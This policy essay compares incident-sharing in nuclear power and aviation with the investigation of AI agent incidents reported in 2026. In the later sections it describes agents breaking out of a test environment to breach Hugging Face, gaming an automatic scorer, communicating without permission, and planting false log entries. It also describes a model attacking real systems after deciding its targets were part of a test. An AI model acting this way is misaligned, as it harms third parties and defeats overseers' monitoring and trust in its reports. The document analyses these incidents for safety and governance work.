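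Airline deaths also vary widely from year to year. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data* gives 380 deaths in 1996, one in 1998, 531 in 2001 (the year of the September 11 hijackings), none in 2002 and three in 2008. Comparing only 1998 with 2008 would suggest that deaths had tripled. Comparisons of longer periods are more reliable, and they show a large improvement. Using figures from the accident investigators, the Flight Safety Foundation reports that American airlines had 71 fatal accidents from 1983 to 2000 and 23 from 2001 to 2017.

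Flying was already becoming safer before CAST existed, though. The Flight Safety Foundation gives the worldwide risk that a passenger would die on a flight:

| Period | Risk of death |
| --- | --- |
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

*Steady Improvement* (Werfelman, 2024) observes that the risk has roughly halved every ten years for five decades. If the American risk had halved from 1998 to 2008 without CAST, it would have ended at 50% of its starting level instead of 17%. CAST could then be credited with at most the difference, and other causes would share the credit even for that. A 2016 FAA document credits the 83% reduction to CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities".

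CAST's next goal was to halve the risk again between 2010 and 2025. A single accident can greatly affect such a target, as when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people.

The evidence that CAST changed conduct is better than the evidence that it reduced deaths. Airlines, manufacturers and unions with opposing interests agreed on a common list of remedies and paid for many of them, which is more than most shared assessments achieve.

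### Why an accident is easier to agree on than a forecast

Nuclear regulators had a good forecast about five years before the accident at Three Mile Island, but they set it aside until the accident forced them to respond. WASH-1400, a government study from 1974, found that small leaks of cooling water were much more likely than the large ones regulators were planning for, and that they could do the same damage. The Kemeny Commission found that the NRC had made no systematic use of the study. By the commission's reading, the study even implied that the country should have expected an accident like Three Mile Island by then, given its 400-odd reactor-years of operation.

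Part of the difference is that an accident settles whether something can happen. Once a small leak has wrecked a core, a company that gave this a 0.1% chance and a company that gave it 20% no longer have grounds to dispute that it is possible, though they may still disagree about how often it will happen again.

Investigators can also trace the causes of an accident, though at Three Mile Island this depended partly on luck. Babcock & Wilcox had temporarily installed a data recorder when the plant started up and never removed it, so it captured much of the accident. The NRC didn't require such a device. The control room's printer ran more than an hour behind events and jammed at one point, losing information. Without the recorder, the utility and the manufacturer would have had more room to dispute what the operators had seen and done.

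Finally, people can test whether a remedy works. A utility can simulate a stuck relief valve and see whether its operators leave the emergency pumps running. The forecasters who debated AI risk had no similar way to test their forecasts for 2100.

People often continue to disagree about blame. The investigators of Flight 514 criticised both the crew and the FAA. A pilots' union and a regulator would weigh those criticisms very differently, but both could support clearer charts and instructions from controllers. With confidential reporting, NASA can learn about a confusing chart without anyone having to decide who was at fault.

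### What shared accident analysis misses

Accident analysis directs attention to accidents that resemble earlier ones. The oil spill commission calls this "preparing to fight the last war". After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, government and industry made oil transport safer and prepared for tanker spills, but they did far too little to apply those lessons to deepwater drilling. In 2010, the blowout of the Deepwater Horizon's well caused a larger spill.

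The method also depends on having survivable accidents to study. Three Mile Island was a catastrophe for its owner, but nearly all of the radioactive iodine stayed inside the plant, and the water in the reactor's cooling loop held about 500,000 times as much as escaped. The industry had time to reform, and the country still had reactors that could be made safer. After a loss of control over AI, developers might not have the chance to apply what they learned to a later model.

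Precursors would then have to supply the lessons, and nobody can count on getting one in time. If a fault causes on average *r* harmless events for every disaster, the chance that a harmless event comes first is

*r* ÷ (*r* + 1)

The chance that a harmless event comes before the first disaster is 91% if there are ten harmless events per disaster, and 50% if there is one. The warning also has to arrive before the disaster. INPO took about three months to circulate its analysis of the Brunswick shutdown. A warning that took this long would have arrived in time for Three Mile Island, which came 18 months after Davis-Besse, but too late for Flight 514, which crashed six weeks after the United crew's escape.

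The same reactor designs run for decades, so a lesson learned in 1977 still applied in 1979. But a frontier AI developer may have replaced the model involved in an incident before other developers have studied the analysis, and the new model may fail in a different way.

Even a well-understood problem can remain unfixed. In 1979 the NRC identified a weakness in the system that supplied water to Davis-Besse's steam generators and recommended a third backup pump, but it gave the owner time to study alternatives. In the mid-1980s, before the pump was in place, equipment failures and operator errors disabled the whole system. The watchdog group POGO complained in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) that 76 high-priority improvements were still missing at 62 or more plants, although the NRC had treated some of the issues as resolved as early as 1978. POGO was campaigning against the NRC,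 but its distinction between agreeing on a fix and installing it is fair. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) addresses this by sending reviewers to check whether plants have carried out the recommendations in its most important reports, according to WANO's *Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs)*.

### The conditions that made sharing work

Nuclear operators and airlines shared embarrassing information under four conditions, which the two industries met in different ways:

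| Condition | Nuclear power | Aviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal protection | A court allowed the NRC to keep INPO's event reports confidential | The FAA grants immunity to people who report |
| A neutral host | INPO, which issues no regulations and doesn't lobby | NASA, which can't punish pilots |
| A regulator behind it | The NRC requires plants to learn from others and can shut them | FAA inspectors check whether airlines have considered shared findings |
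| A common fate | One accident threatens every operator | Airlines fly the same aircraft types and depend on the same airports and controllers |

Legal protection can keep safety information from the public. INPO argued, plausibly, that utilities would become defensive if outsiders could read its criticism, and would aim to satisfy the rules instead of trying to exceed them. But the GAO found that the NRC had dropped about 12 public notices in two years because INPO had already told the industry privately, and it recommended that the NRC publish such notices anyway. The arrangement was tolerable largely because utilities had a separate duty to report significant events to the NRC, and the public could read those reports. INPO's analysis and grades stayed mostly secret, while much of the factual record was open. AI developers could likewise make the facts of an incident public and keep the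 analysis confidential.

INPO is a less neutral host than NASA, since the companies it inspects fund it and run its board. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned its impartiality and accused it of inspecting some plants too leniently. INPO's ties to the industry also give it money and expertise. It had about 400 staff and a budget of $99 million in 2010, and it matched industry salaries, which government inspectors rarely receive. The oil spill commission considered the American Petroleum Institute unfit to host a similar body for oil companies because it lobbied for them and had a record of opposing stricter safety rules.

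The commission was just as firm that a regulator was needed. In 2004, American financial regulators let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. They ended it four years later, after banks such as Bear Stearns badly underestimated the danger of falling house prices. Regulators also deferred to a voluntary plan that electric utilities wrote for storing toxic coal ash, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

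Common fate may be the hardest condition for AI developers to meet. When the commission asked whether oil companies could copy INPO, it found them more varied than nuclear utilities and more worried about revealing technology to competitors or breaking competition law. Frontier developers resemble the oil companies in each of these ways. INPO removes the site's name before sharing a lesson with other operators. Removing an AI company's name would protect it from embarrassment, but the lesson could still reveal a training method that its rivals want.

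## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and their investigation

In July 2026, AI developers had two accidents of their own to study. In the Hugging Face breach, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment. In the other incident, a Claude model attacked a real software project during a cybersecurity test run by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Both incidents were survivable, and developers and outsiders investigated them, but the industry had nothing like INPO to pass on the lessons.

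On 30 July, Anthropic reported three earlier cases in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems. Meta reported a similar attack by one of its models a few days later, according to Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control*. Critics who had dismissed laboratory demonstrations as too contrived now had to explain attacks that models had carried out on real targets without being asked.

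### Who had the logs

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July. OpenAI says that an internal alert on 19 July started an investigation, and that its staff contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials before they realised the two companies were probably looking at the same event. Hugging Face could see what the intruders had done to its systems and OpenAI had a record of what its agents had been trying to do, but neither company could have explained the breach from its own logs alone.

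Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that two of the organisations affected by Anthropic's models hadn't noticed anything until the company contacted them. Only a careful search of Anthropic's logs could reveal those incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company found the first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It found a fourth, from January, while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR, before METR had read any of them. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

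OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour the same day. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices. They had planned on two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps they had pointed out. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left for one another.

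OpenAI limited the review to events between 26 June and 13 July. This excluded the agents' actions in training since May and their later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary under the same title, adds that the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its internal investigation were also out of scope. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning in the public version, compared with over 100 in the private one. The investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing apart from the redactions they marked in the text.

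Wijk and his colleagues acknowledge two other weaknesses. They had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They also knew that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and this affected their judgement about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

Some agents had tried to tamper with the logs of their actions, and more than 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. The false entries were small and easy to notice, but investigators may not be able to trust the transcripts of a more skilful agent at all.

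The evidence about the UK AISI incident was split between AISI, which had run the test and held the logs, and Anthropic, which had built the model. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), dated 4 August, says that AISI's security team detected the activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour. AISI had run the same challenge 122 times with several models, and agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, a rate of 21%, compared with about 1% for the other models combined. AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October.

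| | OpenAI on Hugging Face | METR and Redwood on Hugging Face | AISI on its own test | Anthropic on AISI's test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | Its own logs, models and staff | Transcripts and messages that OpenAI supplied, and talks with staff | Its own logs, and reruns in a simulation | The nine runs in which its model overstepped |
| Control over publication | OpenAI's own | OpenAI could redact | AISI's own | Anthropic's own |
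| Reason to be lenient | It had missed warnings | Hope of future access | It had designed the test | It had trained the model |

The October arrangement seems the best of these. AISI had a reason to blame the model and Anthropic to blame the test, so a finding that both accept is fairly credible. OpenAI, by contrast, controlled nearly all the evidence about its own breach.

### How far the accounts agreed

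OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four patterns of misalignment that contributed to the breach. Agents cheated to get a higher score, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another. OpenAI also blames its own precautions, because it hadn't applied the safeguards it uses for customers to these tests or run its monitors of written reasoning on them.

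Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators, broadly agree with OpenAI about the cheating but describe the motive differently. OpenAI considers attempts to find solutions online a main cause of the breach, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI describes this second motive too, so the accounts differ mostly in emphasis. The difference still matters because another developer might otherwise conclude that keeping the answers off the internet would solve the problem, when an agent trying to fool the scorer would still have a reason to break out.

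(It was all for nothing, as it happens. Many agents had already obtained a correct answer by cheating, but kept going because they thought the scorer would check how they had got it. OpenAI's version didn't check.)

The outside review couldn't test OpenAI's account of its own mistakes, but even that account is damaging. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a test whose agents were exchanging messages, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected service offline, fixed the flaws it knew of and resumed testing two days later. The leaders handling that response didn't grasp that agents had been communicating, although others in the company had seen it. The warning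 from Davis-Besse failed to reach another utility, whereas this communication failure happened within a single company. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

AISI and Anthropic had to interpret attacks by a model that thought its victims weren't real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, without valid justification, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

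*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the attack rate. Follow-ups like this can settle disputes about contrived tests. If the model had attacked only because it believed it was playing a game, as a sceptic could argue, attacks should have become rarer. The sceptic can still reply that the model didn't believe what it was told, but a model that dismisses true statements about who it might hurt is dangerous whatever it believes.

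Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Training could have improved, or the newer models could be better at recognising a test.

A simple example shows why the attack rate alone can't decide this. Suppose an old model never recognises the test and attacks in 20% of runs. A new model attacks in only 5%, but it recognises the test in 75% of runs and never attacks in those. All of its attacks then come from the remaining 25% of runs, so its attack rate when it doesn't recognise the test is

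5% ÷ 25% = 20%

The new model would look four times safer even though it was no safer in real use. Researchers could limit the comparison to runs in which neither model mentions a test, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Recognising a test can also make a model behave less safely, since Mythos 5 apparently treated the idea that it was in a simulation as permission to attack.

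### What another company could learn

Within days of OpenAI's first disclosure, executives at rival AI companies were pressing it to release more details, and it promised a technical report "for everyone", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence.

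OpenAI delivered some quite specific lessons. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Per task, a never-solved one was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

(93% ÷ 198) ÷ (7% ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Difficulty may not be the only cause, because agents with hard tasks also ran for longer. But any developer can, without access to OpenAI's confidential information, check whether its own tests contain impossible tasks and reward agents for reporting them instead of continuing to attempt them.

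OpenAI also found that its current monitors of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. In a test it built afterwards, models compromised infrastructure over 100 times less often when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Both results come from OpenAI's own retrospective tests, and it improved the monitors with hindsight, so another company shouldn't expect quite the same protection against a different kind of incident. Still, they suggest that monitoring tests as closely as products would be an easy first step.

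Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's technical report contains almost none of the models' verbatim reasoning and that OpenAI treats the problem as "mostly prosaic". The second complaint is a little unfair, since in an accompanying post OpenAI quotes a good deal of reasoning and warns that today's capabilities make loss-of-control incidents possible. The first complaint is stronger, because rival developers need to see how the models' habits developed to judge whether their own training produces the same ones, and OpenAI has published only selected trends from one training run.

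METR has since asked for much wider access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR argues that companies should track such incidents systematically and that independent researchers should lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Those researchers would need to run the models involved and analyse the training data. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents. In its own assessment, the company attributes them partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in its models, and METR may be able to say whether it agrees.

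### METR's collection of incidents

A single breach can't show how common such behaviour is. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. It began as part of METR's risk report on four companies, and METR adds new cases as it finds them.

| Source | Incidents |
| --- | --- |
| METR's own tests of models that companies had shared | 18 |
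| Anthropic's public documents about its models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies in METR's pilot, which shared them anonymously | 2 |

METR scores each case for overreach, meaning how far an agent knowingly exceeded its task, and for deception. Twenty-five cases involve both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases if the companies had applied it. OpenAI's monitors weren't running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach.

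The case counts can't be used to compare companies because they depend on how much each company discloses about its failures. Anthropic's documents supply seven times as many cases as OpenAI's. But if two companies each had 50 incidents, and one published 20 while the other published 3, the more open company would look nearly seven times worse. METR also picked only the most interesting cases from more than 100 instances of successful cheating in its own tests, and it can't rule out that companies missed or didn't report much more severe incidents.

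The two anonymous cases are the closest parallel here to INPO's practice of removing a site's name before sharing a lesson. Two is a small number for four companies whose agents do a great deal of engineering work, but the cases show that a company will tell an assessor about an embarrassing incident if the public can't tell whose it was. METR could offer the same terms to companies outside the pilot.

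### Gaps in the reporting rules

Nearly everything the public knows about these incidents came from developers, victims, government testers and researchers who chose to publish. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), California officials said that the Hugging Face breach didn't meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU, but the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation, and developers don't have to routinely share what they learn with one another. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, adds that the EU's rules might not cover the model most responsible for the breach, because OpenAI used it only internally.

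Kara makes seven recommendations, and the summer's events illustrate the need for most of them:

| Recommendation | What happened in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Require reports of near misses | A break-in at another company fell below California's threshold |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | OpenAI's agents first misbehaved in training, in May |
| Require independent investigations of serious cases | OpenAI set the scope of the METR and Redwood review |
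| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | OpenAI connected its agents to the breach four days after Hugging Face disclosed it |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Anthropic found a January incident in old transcripts in August |
| Try out legal protection for early, candid reports | Companies gave METR two incidents on condition of anonymity |
| Require plans to fix faults, check them and share the lessons | OpenAI published its plan voluntarily, and the outside reviewers couldn't assess it |

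Near misses may be the hardest to define. If a law covers every attempt by an agent to cheat, a regulator could receive thousands of reports a week and read few of them. If it covers only actual harm, no regulator would have received a report of the May activity at OpenAI. METR's scoring suggests a workable compromise, requiring developers to report any case where an agent knowingly defeats a security control, whether or not it causes harm.

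On 28 October, at a virtual leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland, Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot scheme for sharing information about serious AI incidents. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that he modelled the scheme on aviation and wanted it to include near misses that existing rules don't cover. Interested countries would first agree on incident categories and which details to share, then look for a secure way to exchange them. In November, the UN Secretary-General also called for countries to share near misses.

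A common set of categories is a sensible place to begin, as Bucknall and colleagues' analysis suggested, but governments mostly don't have the logs. Wong pointed out that what is known about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers. A country can report what happened to its hospitals or banks, but the transcript showing why an agent acted as it did will usually belong to a company abroad. Participants will therefore learn much more from the pilot if developers take part or if national laws, along the lines Kara suggests, require them to supply the facts.

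### Whether the incidents brought the developers together

Several steps towards joint action followed the Hugging Face breach.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents were responsible for the breach |
| 28 July | Over 1,100 employees of AI companies publish the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development |
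| 30 July to early August | Anthropic, Meta and AISI disclose further incidents |
| August | OpenAI discloses early evidence that its Astra model might reach its "Critical" cyber threshold |
| September | Dario Amodei calls for slower gains in capability. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk back him |
| By October | Anthropic is among six companies to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators |
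| Late 2026 or early 2027 | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI |

The three companies would create the Standards Authority themselves, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

The events in the table aren't simply cause and effect. The breach may well have brought in signatures for the letter, but it can't have created the campaign behind it. The letter came out only a week after OpenAI's disclosure, and its organisers had probably been at work for longer than that. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* gives much of the credit for the letter to two groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, and treats the letter as a landmark in a longer campaign.

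The leaders who backed Amodei's call were not consistently those whose companies had disclosed incidents. Meta disclosed an attack by one of its models, but Axios did not name its chief executive in *AI leaders beg* among the call's backers. It did name Hassabis and Musk, although neither Google nor Musk's company had disclosed a comparable attack that summer. The incidents may still have made leaders more cautious, since everyone could read about OpenAI's breach and a leader may learn from a rival's accident, but something else must explain who responded.

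Growing capabilities may well have contributed to developers' caution. OpenAI gives two separate reasons for strengthening its safeguards, the breach and Astra's capabilities. It would presumably have done some of this without the breach. The two causes are hard to separate because the breach itself demonstrated what agents could do. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. A company that accepts this has a reason to slow down even if it hasn't had an accident.

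Politicians also applied pressure. *UK AISI Finds Frontier Models Autonomously Chose Deception During Cybersecurity Evaluation* (Callahan, 2026) reports that sponsors of a proposed AI Kill Switch Act in the United States said AISI's findings made their bill more urgent. In September, the European Commission and 22 countries signed a declaration calling for control of frontier models. A company that expects regulation may prefer to propose its own version first, much as DuPont preferred a treaty it could accept. The plan for a standards body without government oversight fits this explanation well, but Amodei's request for a law with outside testing and government power to block risky training fits it less well.

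Commercial advantage is another possible motive, since leading companies gain if everyone slows down while they are ahead. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture". Astral Codex Ten mentions a conspiracy theory that OpenAI and Anthropic were behind the staff letter. But OpenAI slowed down alone, which a company that wanted only to protect its lead would have little reason to do. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold, at what it called significant cost. This suggests that at least some of the concern is real, though OpenAI also had a damaged reputation to repair.

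Of the changes that followed, the incidents most likely influenced those that closely match their causes. After its agents misbehaved in an unmonitored test, OpenAI began to require monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. The rule applies to models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the breach. Responders must now pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In September, OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing misaligned behaviour and published six reports. AISI no longer allows internet access as standard in its cyber tests.

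*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had released the successor to Mythos 5 without giving it to the institute (AISI), the first time it had bypassed AISI. This was five weeks after AISI disclosed what Mythos 5 had done, and in the same month as Amodei's call for slower progress. The timing doesn't establish a motive. The two organisations' paired reports in October don't show that they had a settled arrangement, since the reports concerned a model that had already been tested and AISI didn't get to examine the next one before its release.

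### How the companies read the same events

OpenAI calls the breach a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Anthropic at first interpreted AISI's incident more narrowly. In its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), it called for a conversation about "how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents", which treats the problem as largely one of testing. By October, after studying the transcripts, Anthropic was calling its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". This is one of the few public cases of a developer judging its own product more harshly after reading shared evidence.

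Anthropic distinguishes its own incidents from the others. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' internet access in the first three to a third party's misconfiguration, whereas AISI had granted access deliberately. OpenAI's agents had to break out to reach the internet, but Claude did not in either case. Someone who worries mainly about containment will therefore find OpenAI's breach much more alarming, while someone who worries about what a model does once it has access may see little difference.

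Hugging Face's chief executive, whose company was the victim, asked for openness and better defences. LeCun saw engineering failures. One of the three outside investigators wrote in a personal capacity that this was "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get" (Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*). All three had access to the same public accounts. The investigations established what the agents did, and to a fair extent why, but not how likely a much worse incident is. Without published estimates from OpenAI and Anthropic, nobody can measure whether their views of that risk moved closer.

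### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Competition law generally lets rivals reach the same decision independently but restricts agreements between them to limit what they sell, so the case depends on whether the companies made such an agreement or acted independently.

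A joint commitment would be the best evidence that the companies now agree about the danger, but it would also be the plaintiffs' best evidence. Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

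The risk probably depends on what the companies agree about. Telling a rival that impossible tasks make agents break rules doesn't limit anyone's output, but agreeing not to release a stronger model before a certain date clearly could. The Standards Authority could do either. Because three competitors run it with no government involved, it would have to be careful about any standard that delays a product.

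Published investigations offer a partial way around the problem. A company that strengthens its monitoring after reading Wijk and colleagues, or delays a model after reading AISI, can cite its own reason for doing so without having talked to a competitor. This helps only with precautions that are worth taking alone. A company that would slow down only if its rivals did the same would still need either an agreement that the courts will tolerate or a law that binds them all.
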